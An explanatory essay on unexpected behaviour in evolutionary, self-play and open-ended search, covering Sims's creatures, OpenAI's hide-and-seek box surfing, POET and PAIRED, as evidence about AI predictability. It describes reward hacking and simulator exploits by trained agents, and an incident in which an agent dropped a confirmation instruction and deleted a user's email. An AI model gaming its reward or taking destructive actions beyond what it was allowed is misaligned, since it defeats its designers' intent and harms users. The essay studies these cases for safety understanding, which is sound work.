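# Unexpected behavior in coevolution and open-ended search: what it shows about the predictability of AI

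## What coevolution and open-ended search are, and what counts as a surprise

Coevolution and open-ended search produce computer programs by trial and selection instead of having people write them. In coevolution, two or more populations of programs adapt to each other, so an improvement in one changes the task the others face. Open-ended search has no final goal, and researchers hope it will keep producing new results. Both methods have a reputation for unexpected outcomes, which AI safety researchers cite as evidence about how predictable AI is.

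In one of the best-known cases, from 1994, Karl Sims, who worked on computer graphics, wanted simulated creatures that could move over land. Each creature was a set of connected blocks, with a small network of simple computing units that turned signals from its sensors into forces at its joints. Sims's program generated both the bodies and the networks, placed each creature on a floor with gravity and friction, and scored it by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories from the researchers involved, reports that the program instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body has potential energy before it moves, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some creatures somersaulted as they fell, which carried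 them further. Sims fixed the problem by letting every body settle under gravity before the scoring began, and later creatures crawled, hopped and walked.

### The methods

Sims used an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score or survive best. A typical run started with 300 random creatures. The program tested them all, kept the best fifth, replaced the rest with altered copies and combinations of the survivors, and repeated this for 50 to 100 generations. In this kind of search, designers specify what they want mainly through the *fitness function*, the score that decides which candidates stay, and nothing in Sims's program defined a leg.

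*Reinforcement learning* usually trains a single program, called an agent, which tries actions and receives a numerical reward. After each batch of attempts, a training procedure adjusts the agent's *policy* (the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions) toward the actions that earned more. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt. At first it moves more or less at random, but training makes the movements that collect dirt more frequent. However, a robot that punctured its own bag could keep earning reward by collecting the same dirt forever. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the goal or in how someone measures success.

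In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, combined reinforcement learning with self-play. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the difficulty rose without anyone adjusting it. AlphaGo learned to win with moves that human professionals would rarely have chosen.

Coevolution puts separate populations in place of the copies. Sims built an example of this too. In the video *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, some of the block creatures compete in pairs for control of a green cube. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two creatures' distances from the cube when time runs out, then, leaving aside an adjustment for creatures that touch it, the first creature's score is

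1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and the second creature's score is the same with the distances exchanged. A creature that ends one unit away while its rival is three units away gets 1.5, and the rival gets 0.5. The two scores always average 1, so a creature that has not changed at all will see its score fall as the rival population gets better. This is the main difference from the walking experiment, where a given gait earned the same score in every generation. In some runs one population found a way to reach the cube, the other found a way to push it aside or cover it up, and the lead changed hands many times. A sequence of ever new tasks that competitors set one another in this way, without a designer choosing them, is an *autocurriculum*. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment of 2019, in which seekers came to "surf" on top of boxes, is the most famous case.

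All of these searches can still have a fixed aim, such as speed, dirt or victory. Ecoffet and colleagues call such a search *directed* and contrast it with *open-ended search*, in which the experimenter sets up conditions and waits to see what arises. Their example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Ray wrote one short program that copied itself and released it into a shared block of computer memory. The copies competed for space and sometimes contained errors. Ray did not score the programs, and a program persisted only if it kept being copied. Parasites appeared that used other programs' code to reproduce, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

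"Keeps producing new things" is a loose criterion, since a television showing static also produces a picture that no one has seen before. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a stricter one. They imagine an observer who watches a system's products (they say "artifacts") one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is *novel* if, for an observer who stops learning at *t*, there is always some later product that is harder to predict than any given earlier one:

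for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

where E stands for the average over chance. It is *learnable* if a longer history always helps, that is, if E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. An open-ended system has both properties. Static fails on novelty: once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, nothing further is harder to predict than what came before. A television that jumps to an arbitrary new channel every so often fails on learnability, because the old channels give no help with the next one.

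Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. The designs are new to a mouse, but it cannot learn from them. An engineering student finds them new and can learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them.

### Surprise and the observer

The usual definition of surprise also depends on an observer. Lehman and colleagues define it as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or theory, and they add that it is a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience. A program can surprise even the person who wrote every instruction in it, because, according to a well-known result in computer science, there is no way to learn the outcome of many programs except by running them.

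Anyone who has just read that tall creatures fall over will probably think Sims should have expected it. Lehman and colleagues attribute this reaction to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and they ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway. The request seems fair, but a drawback of defining surprise this way is that a report of surprise reflects both the search and how hard somebody had thought about it beforehand.

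An older proposal tries to separate the two. Artificial life is the field that builds lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry, and by the late 1990s its researchers were applying the word "emergent" to almost anything unexpected. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), proposed to reserve the word for systems that meet three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language *L*₁.
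- **Observation.** The observer knows the design fully, but describes the behavior of the running system as a whole, in a language *L*₂.
- **Surprise.** The two languages are distinct, and the causal link from what the designer programmed in *L*₁ to what the observer sees in *L*₂ is not obvious to the observer.

Langton's ant passes the test. The "ant" is a marker on a grid of black and white squares. When it lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right; when it lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant comes to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction, and nothing in the two rules suggests this. A robot that follows walls fails the test, although the researcher who described it had called its behavior emergent. Its program had one routine for avoiding obstacles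 and another for seeking walls, and an observer who knows this can work out that the robot will follow walls.

The test is how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to connect the two descriptions. Sims's creatures do rather badly by that standard. They surprised Sims, so they meet the definition that Lehman and colleagues use. But an observer who knows that the score was average speed over ten seconds, and that bodies could start at any height, needs perhaps a minute to see why falling scored well. Many of the anecdotes about evolving programs are like this, startling when they happened but easy to explain afterward. The judgment can also change over time. Ronald and colleagues judged that simulated flocks of birds, which steer by three simple rules, were a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer were by 1999, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar.

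Ronald and colleagues also note that a researcher who equates emergence with a departure from what the observer's model predicts would want to write down her expectations before running the experiment. This is good advice for any claim of surprise, because a researcher with a written forecast is much less likely to remember a result as more or less surprising than it was.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, also distinguish two degrees of surprise: "unsurprising surprise", which stays within well-defined bounds, and "surprising surprise", which leaves the observer completely taken aback. They imagine an engineer who evolves a cleaning robot that picks up 72% of the litter in an office. The engineer cannot explain the robot's strange paths across the floor, but the client can rely on the measured percentage, at least in that office. An earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent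 Engineering, and Artificial Life*, describes a neural network that recognizes faces with 98.5% accuracy in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall, because the lighting is different. The engineer understands the mechanism equally poorly in both examples, but only the robot's performance stays within the expected bounds.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

When people call a search unpredictable, they may mean that its designers did not foresee what it did, which is surprise in the sense above. They may also mean that its result varies when it is rerun with a different random seed (the number that fixes its chance events), or that nobody can put a limit on the harm it might do. Arguments about AI often switch between these meanings, but even very small programs can show that each can be true without the others.

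The behavior of Langton's ant was surprising, but it is repeatable and harmless. Nobody foresaw the "highway", the repeating diagonal pattern the ant eventually builds. The ant has no random element, so every run from the same starting grid produces the same highway, and it can do nothing except move and color squares.

An example of variation alone is a program that picks a number *x* between 0 and 1 from the computer's clock, repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and draws a dot for each value. The rule is chaotic. A small difference between two starting numbers doubles, on average, at every step, so two runs that start one ten-billionth apart are unrelated after about 33 steps. The programmer cannot predict where the hundredth dot will fall, but this is harmless. The programmer chose the rule because it behaves this way, and would be surprised only if it stopped doing so.

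Suppose a script deletes every file on a large shared disk that no one has opened for a year. Its author knows exactly what it does, and two runs on identical disks delete the same files. But if no one has a record of what the files are for, no one can predict the damage. The script might delete old holiday photographs or the only copy of a clinic's records.

| Program | Did the designer foresee the behavior? | Do repeated runs agree? | Can anyone bound the harm? |
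|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's ant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chaotic drawing program | Yes, in kind | No | Yes |
| Midnight deletion script | Yes | Yes | No |

The same separation appears in engineering practice. Ronald and Sipper describe an evolutionary algorithm that works out how to stack products on a pallet. Its running time varies wildly, but this troubles only the engineer who has to run it, because any arrangement it delivers is easy to understand and safe to use. They contrast it with a program that distributes work among web servers. That program is well built and effective, but its performance sometimes degrades so badly under heavy load that it affects the customer and makes the program a commercial risk.

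Whether a system is predictable also depends on what one is trying to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the predictability of AI as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", such as performance or safety. It argues that for systems meant to produce something new, forecasting those indicators makes more sense than forecasting everything the systems will do. The user of the pallet program, for example, can be confident that the boxes will fit without knowing where each one will go.

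Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, treat the three matters separately, although they believe that open-ended AI suffers from all of them. They measure risk as the harm an observer expects from a future product, given what the observer has seen so far, and they count the product as acceptably safe if its expected harm is below some threshold. This is weaker than a bound on harm, because an average can be small even when the worst case is terrible, and because the estimate relies on the observer's own model of the system, which may be wrong. Surprise matters here because an observer whose forecasts of a system keep failing has little reason to trust their own estimate of its risks.

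However, people can limit the harm an AI does without predicting its behavior. Sheth and colleagues cite a recent incident with OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf. The user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, an automatic step that condenses the memory dropped the instruction, and the agent began to delete the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues present this as a failure that was hard to predict, and it probably was. But an agent with read-only permission could not have deleted any email, however it behaved, and someone could have known that in advance.

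Sims's falling creatures are evidence of surprise and little else. Nothing was at stake in the simulation. Sims did find that separate runs could produce completely different ways of moving, but the falling would have been just as unexpected if every run had ended in it. We can also ask which of the three kinds of unpredictability every other cited case supports, and for what sort of system, from Tierra's parasites to the agents that companies now connect to real inboxes.

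## The hide-and-seek experiment: what was expected and what was not

The designers of the hide-and-seek experiment have described both what they expected and what happened, which makes it a good case to examine in detail. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether competition in a simple game could lead agents to use tools without any reward for using them. The agents learned to build shelters and climb ramps. Much later in training, they also learned to ride around on top of boxes, which nobody on the team had foreseen.

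### The game and the training

The game takes place in a square arena inside MuJoCo, a physics engine (a program that calculates how solid bodies move and collide). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena holds three to nine boxes, two ramps, and some fixed walls and rooms, and a program generates a new layout for each game. An agent can turn, and it moves by applying a horizontal force to its own body. It can grab and drag an object close in front of it. It can also lock an object in place, after which only its own team can unlock it. Agents know where a box or another agent is only when they can see it.

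A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. At each later step, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A hidden hider therefore loses points when a teammate is in view, which gives the hiders a reason to cooperate. An agent that goes outside an 18-meter square loses 10 points. Agents get no points for touching a box or a ramp.

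OpenAI trained the agents by self-play with a standard reinforcement learning method. Besides the policy, training used a second network that estimated how much reward was still to come. It could see the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents, but had no part in choosing their moves. The journalist Thor Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that about 4,000 games ran in parallel, and that the agents played nearly 500 million in five days.

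### Six stages

At first the agents moved more or less at random. The seekers then learned to chase and the hiders to run. Next the hiders used the preparation time to push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and stay inside. The seekers responded by dragging a ramp to the shelter wall, climbing it and jumping in. The hiders then started each game by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and seekers cannot unlock what hiders have locked, so this seemed to leave the seekers with no way in.

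An agent can still climb a locked ramp. The seekers learned to bring a box to the edge of the arena, walk up the ramp, step onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. OpenAI calls this "box surfing". In the last stage, the hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

The table shows how many games the agents played before each strategy appeared. The first five entries come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from a November 2019 *Quanta Magazine* article, "Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools", which also describes what the team had expected.

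| Stage | New strategy | Games played | The team's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | From early on | Predicted |
| 2 | Building shelters | About 25 million | Predicted |
| 3 | Climbing in with ramps | About 100 million | Not surprising |
| 4 | Locking ramps out of reach | About 110 million | Not surprising, and probably the end |
| 5 | Box surfing | About 380 million | Not foreseen |
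| 6 | Locking all boxes first | About 458 million | After the expected end |

These counts are approximate. Quanta Magazine reports that box surfing appeared after almost 390 million games. In a separate comparison of training runs at different scales, Baker and colleagues write that their default model needed 132.3 million games, or nearly 32 billion steps, to reach stage 4. That is about a fifth more than the 110 million in their account of the stages. The two figures may come from different runs. A strategy also spreads gradually, so the count depends on how common it must be before it is considered to have emerged.

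### What the team had expected

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. They could have been unsurprised by a stage without having predicted it. They presumably had climbing in mind when they put ramps in the arena, but Quanta does not report that the team predicted the hiders would take the ramps away.

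Baker and colleagues write that they originally believed ramp defense would be the last stage. This was the most specific expectation, and it was reasonable, since the hiders had apparently removed the seekers' only useful tool. Box surfing appeared some 270 million games after ramp defense, more than twice as many games as the agents had needed for the first four stages together. A team that had stopped at 300 million games would have had good reason to report that its forecast was correct.

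Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Quanta that the team had not expected box surfing, and told Benson that it was probably what surprised them most. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

The researchers made all of these statements after they saw the results. Hindsight may have made the first four stages seem more expected than they were, and the researchers may have overstated their surprise at other results because surprise makes a better story. I give more weight to the remark about ramp defense than to the others because it describes a definite belief that turned out to be wrong, and the researchers gained little by admitting it.

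### Why box surfing works

A person walks by pushing backward on whatever is underfoot, which pushes the person forward. Someone who stands on a crate, holds on to it and tries to walk will not move it across the floor, because the forward push on the body and the backward push on the crate cancel out.

The hide-and-seek agents have no feet. When an agent moves, the program simply adds a force to its body, and no other object receives the opposite push. Baker and colleagues explain that the program does this whether or not the agent is on the ground. Suppose an agent of mass *m* stands on a box of mass *M* and grabs it, so that the two move as one body. If the agent applies a force *F* to itself, and friction between the box and the floor is *f*, the acceleration of both is

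*a* = (*F* − *f*) / (*m* + *M*)

The box slides whenever *F* is greater than *f*. For the person on the crate, *F* would be zero, because the two pushes cancel.

Surfing also requires that an agent can climb a locked ramp, that it can grab the box it is standing on, and that the box is unlocked. The hiders could control only the last of these conditions, and in stage 6 they locked the boxes.

Researchers disagree about whether to call box surfing a bug. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a recent collection of anecdotes about surprising AI, describes it as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator, MuJoCo. But it also quotes OpenAI's explanation, which attributes surfing to the way agents move. MuJoCo correctly calculated the effects of a force that the designers had specified, so fixing every error in the simulator would not have stopped the seekers from surfing.

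Box surfing seems best described as a *simulator exploit*, a strategy that succeeds by using an error or simplification in the simulated world. Here it was a simplification that allowed a force to push on nothing, which is a mistake by the standard of the realistic physical world OpenAI wanted. In their discussion, Baker and colleagues include box surfing among the cases where agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design" of the environment.

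This distinction affects whether anyone could have foreseen the behavior. An undiscovered error in a physics engine is hard to anticipate, but the designers knew the rule about forces because they chose it. Anyone who had asked what happens when an agent tries to move while standing on a box could have worked out the answer, much as one can work out why Sims's tall creatures fell over. The whole sequence, in which the seekers get on top of a box by using the ramps that the hiders had locked away from them, would have been harder to foresee.

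### Other exploits, and a surprise without one

Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of three other exploits:

- **Running away.** Before OpenAI introduced the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it forever.
- **Removing ramps.** Hiders used the way MuJoCo handles contact between objects to get ramps out of the play area altogether.
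- **Launching.** Seekers found that they could throw themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Dharna and colleagues give more detail on the first two. In early versions the arena had no boundary, and the hiders ran backward while holding a wall between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. This is compatible with OpenAI's "rare cases" if few training runs found the trick but it worked whenever they did. OpenAI responded by adding outer walls as well as the penalty. The hiders removed a ramp by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which made it pass through the wall.

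Only the ramp that went through the wall clearly involved a physics error. The hiders could run away without one because they were rewarded for being out of sight and the designers had not required them to stay nearby. This is a *misspecified goal*, a reward that an agent can increase without doing what the designer wanted. As with Sims's creatures, nothing outside the simulation was at risk.

The researchers were also surprised by a strategy that did not rely on an exploit. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the hiders had food to protect. The team expected the hiders to build one large fort. The hiders trapped the seekers instead, which the team called "completely surprising". Trapping an opponent is an ordinary move that breaks no law of physics, so better simulation probably would not have prevented this surprise, though it would have prevented some of the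 others in the project.

### How much depended on the training

The rules of the game always allowed box surfing, but whether the agents found it depended on how OpenAI trained them. One important choice was the batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update. With batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached stage 4 in the number of games allotted. From 32,000 upward, a larger batch made little difference to the number of games needed, although it greatly shortened the training time. A laboratory with less computing power might have run the same game, seen nothing beyond ramp use, and concluded that the agents would do nothing unexpected.

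Two other changes had a similar effect. When Baker and colleagues limited the second network to what the agents could see, training never got past stage 3. When they reduced the random variation between games, fewer stages appeared. A likely reason is that agents in a fixed layout can learn one arrangement that works, so they need a general skill less.

The paper's learning curves cover three random seeds, which is enough to suggest that the progression was not a fluke, but not enough to estimate how often it would happen. Even if all three runs reached a given stage, the true rate could be well below 100%, since a stage that only 37% of runs reach would still appear in all three about one time in twenty.

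### Later versions of the game

Later work on hide-and-seek has mostly reproduced the stages that OpenAI expected. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested a new system for large-scale reinforcement learning on the game. They reached the same solution as OpenAI up to five times faster, and solved a harder variant using more than 15,000 processor cores. The last stage they list is locking the ramps. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both projects.

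Two other projects used a smaller arena with a room in one corner. In *AutoDIME* (2022), where a "teacher" program chose the layouts, the agents went through four stages, although the published progression comes from a single seed. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also lists four stages for this arena, ending with ramp defense.

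Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed the game much more. Their agents could fly, so the researchers left out the ramps. They also rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows, and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. The agents learned to chase and to build forts. They report that forts took 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI, but OpenAI's figure counts games of 240 steps each. The comparison is also unfair because OpenAI's hiders had to discover the use of boxes without any reward for it.

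A more recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026) from the MirroS lab, replaces the untrained agents with a pretrained AI model. One hider and one seeker see the arena only as images and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each writes notes on what worked, which it can consult in later rounds. The hider built a shelter by round 4, within 20 games, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within 50 games. The MirroS researchers warn against treating this as a direct measure of efficiency, because their model had already learned about objects and tools in pretraining, whereas OpenAI's agents started from nothing. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment.

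None of these five projects reports box surfing. This is weak evidence that box surfing is rare, since most of the projects used simpler arenas or far fewer games, and some may have stopped once they reached ramp defense. Still, other groups have repeated only the part of the result that did not surprise OpenAI. It is unclear how often a new run of the original experiment would lead to box surfing.

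### What the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use their skills on five new tasks: counting objects, locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in the right order, arranging boxes according to a plan, and building a shelter around an object. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch, and with agents that had learned in the same arena without opponents, by seeking out situations they had rarely encountered. The agents without opponents had moved boxes around with no obvious purpose.

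The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three of the five tasks, the two that involved locks and the one that involved building from a plan. They had no advantage in building a shelter, even though they had built shelters in many millions of games. OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to adapt to a new purpose. It would be a mistake to infer from the videos that the agents had a general understanding of shelters or tools.

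Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, was one of the outside experts who had similar doubts at the time. He asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits an agent to one niche, or the ability of humans and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer results suggest that OpenAI came closer to imitating evolution. Baker himself told Quanta that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent".

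Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, doubted that the experiment was useful and asked whether it should surprise anyone after AI's successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Igor Mordatch, one of the OpenAI researchers, thought it was different because the agents had taught themselves to make tools. Jaśkowski has a point, since by 2019 an expert could have predicted that self-play on this scale would produce something new. Ronald and Sipper call this unsurprising surprise. But the expert would not have known from that prediction to look out for agents riding on boxes.

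The game also leaves limited room for further surprises. Baker and colleagues call its strategy space "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would go beyond the six stages without changes to the environment. If they are right, hide-and-seek is not open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define the term, because it eventually stops producing anything new. Baker and colleagues had earlier expected the game to end at stage 4, but when they made this later prediction they had seen the agents play for tens of millions of games after the hiders learned to lock the boxes.

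## Surprises when environments are generated along with the agents

Hide-and-seek might have gone further if its environment had changed. In several other systems, a program changes the environment while the agents learn, which can surprise experimenters in more ways. The program may build an environment nobody had in mind. An agent may acquire a skill by an unlikely route, such as practice on a task that seems to have little to do with it. The agent's final behavior may also be unexpected, as box surfing was.

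Designers have more control over some of these surprises than others. A program that generates environments does so by changing an *encoding*, the set of numbers or symbols that describes an environment. Designers can know before running the program that anything the encoding cannot describe will never appear. They can predict much less from the encoding about how an agent will acquire a skill.

### POET

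Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe an algorithm that creates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. The walker is a two-dimensional figure with two legs, motors at its hips and knees, and ten rangefinders that sense the ground. At each time step it earns

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor effort)

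A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

Five settings describe a course. For the first three, the program stores a range and draws the size of each obstacle from it.

| Setting | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
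| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats four operations:

1. The program makes new courses by randomly changing the settings of existing ones. It only copies a course whose own walker scores at least 200.
2. It tests each new course with a walker inherited from the parent course, and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses that are unlike earlier ones. The main experiments kept 20 courses active, and the oldest made way for new ones.
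3. It trains every walker on its own course.
4. At intervals, it tries every walker on all the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training. If a visitor scores higher than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

For the training, Wang and colleagues used a method called evolution strategies. If θ is the list of weights in the walker's neural network and *E* is the score, one step changes θ to

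θ + α × (1/*n*σ) × Σ *E*(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The method tries *n* slightly altered copies of the network (512 in these experiments) and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well. Each εᵢ is the list of random numbers used to alter one copy, σ sets how large the alterations are, and α sets how far the weights move.

In one case, transferring a walker between courses produced a better gait than training on a single course. On flat ground, a walker learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, the program made a copy of the flat course with small stumps added. The copy started with the crouching walker, which kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations the walker there learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the program tried this walker on the original flat course, where it outscored the crouching walker and replaced it. With further training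 there, it reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfer and trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, it never stood up and reached only 309.

The surprise here is that a walker on flat ground improved because a copy of it had met stumps, which flat ground does not have. The course and the final behavior are unsurprising, since small stumps are among the first obstacles the encoding allows and anyone would have wanted the walker to walk upright. The reason stumps discourage crouching is also easy to see afterward. But each run included about 19,000 occasions on which walkers from other courses competed for a place, and nobody could have picked out this one in advance.

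Newcomers won on about half of those occasions. This probably overstates how often transfer helped, because scores vary by chance and Wang and colleagues later found that their test had accepted some walkers that were no better. Transfer still mattered overall, since POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category in three runs without it.

### Could a more direct method have done the same?

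Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch, with the same training method, on each of five difficult courses that POET had solved. The best score in five attempts at each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 that counts as success. The walkers had learned to go forward until they met a dangerous obstacle and then stop. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out. Walkers lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still, so a small change in behavior usually lowered the score.

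The researchers also tested a curriculum, a series of courses that led gradually from flat ground to a chosen target. A program generated each new course by leaving each setting of the previous one alone or moving it one step closer to the target. The walker advanced when it scored 200, and it received as much training as POET had used to reach the same target. The curriculum often succeeded when a target exceeded only one of three thresholds, for stump height, gap width and roughness, but it failed when a target exceeded two or three.

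This is good evidence that the obvious ways to solve these courses do not work. It is weaker evidence that POET is better for a task chosen in advance, because Wang and colleagues selected the targets from courses that POET had already solved. POET might never have come close to a hard course designed before the run, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, also point out that the POET results came from only three runs and that researchers still knew little about how the algorithm behaves.

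The designers could have worked out the limits of the courses from the encoding alone. POET could not produce moving obstacles, low ceilings or gaps wider than 10 units. They could also have worked out rough limits on the final behavior, since the walker's body was fixed and could only jump so far, but they had no comparable way to work out limits on the routes.

### Enhanced POET

The fixed list of obstacles also limited how long POET could keep producing anything new. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to the network, so the landscape can become increasingly intricate.

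With no list of obstacles, the program needed another way to tell whether a course was new. The revised algorithm ranks all the walkers, past and present, by their scores on each course, and treats two courses as different if they rank the walkers differently. Suppose there are five walkers, and the program converts their ranks to −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it comes first among tall stumps because it can step over them. If the other four stay in the same order, each of them moves by 0.25 and the one with the raised leg moves by 1. The distance between the courses is then

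√(1² + 4 × 0.25²) ≈ 1.12

If two neighbors in the ranking had swapped places, the distance would be about 0.35. The measure does not depend on stumps or gaps, so researchers could use it for environments that don't involve walking. But it required 82% more computation than the original measure when Wang and colleagues tried it with the old encoding.

They also made it harder for a visiting walker to take over a course. The visitor now had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both immediately and after a training step. This produced equally varied and difficult courses with about 80% of the computation.

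They measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that some walker later solved. In the original POET, the count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the new version, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000.

This time the researchers designed a curriculum by hand, flattening each target landscape completely and then raising it to its full height in steps of 2%. They tried this on 15 targets from five runs, with two training methods. It succeeded on some of the landscapes from early in the runs but did much worse than POET on those from the middle and end. The same caution applies as before, since POET had solved every target.

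The new encoding made the environments much harder to foresee, but the network still gives only one height for each position, so it cannot describe a tunnel or an overhang. Wang and colleagues expect that such a simple world will eventually run out of new courses that the walker can cross. They report walkers that crossed extremely jagged ground and braced for landing after long falls, and describe the skills as "sometimes beyond what we might even expect possible". They had not written down what they expected, so it is hard to say how large this surprise was.

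Dharna, Togelius and Soros found odder behavior when they adapted POET to video games. In one game, an agent has to take a key to a door while monsters roam the level. One agent picked up the key, killed a monster and then swung its sword forever. The game gave points for killing monsters, and an agent could earn more that way than by winning. The researchers then tried a reward that depended only on reaching the door quickly and staying alive. The agents had solved 64% of playable levels in the first run, and they solved 90% and 83% in two new runs. The misspecified goal explains the sword swinging better than the generated environments do. Those probably mattered little, because the swinging occurred on a level much like the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

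### PAIRED

POET judges difficulty by two fixed scores that its designers chose. A method called PAIRED compares two agents instead. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained three neural networks together. The *adversary* builds an environment. The *protagonist*, which is the agent the researchers want to train, and a second agent, the *antagonist*, then both attempt it. The adversary's reward is the *regret*:

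regret = *U*(antagonist) − *U*(protagonist)

where *U* is an agent's total reward. Training also pushes the antagonist to increase the regret and the protagonist to reduce it.

Suppose reaching a goal earns an agent up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions. If a wall surrounds the goal, both agents get 0 and the regret is 0. If the goal is so close that both get 0.9, the regret is also 0. The adversary gains only when the antagonist outscores the protagonist, for example by 0.7 to 0.2. Because quick solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest environment that the protagonist cannot yet solve.

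A simpler method rewards the adversary whenever the protagonist does badly. Adversaries trained this way put the goal out of reach, which earns them the reward but teaches the protagonist nothing. The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary could push on the robot's joints, and Dennis and colleagues gradually raised the limit on its strength. After the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The adversary's reward misspecifies the goal of building environments, and anyone who has read it can easily predict the environments that result.

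In the main experiments, the PAIRED adversary filled in a grid by placing the agent, then the goal, then blocks one at a time. As training went on, the shortest path to the goal grew longer and the blocks began to form maze-like corridors. Dennis and colleagues note that the idea of a maze was "never explicitly specified", and that random placement would be very unlikely to produce such a layout. They then tested the protagonist on human-designed layouts. It reached the goal in 40% of attempts at one called Labyrinth and 18% at one called Maze. Agents trained against the simpler adversary reached it in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts never reached it in either.

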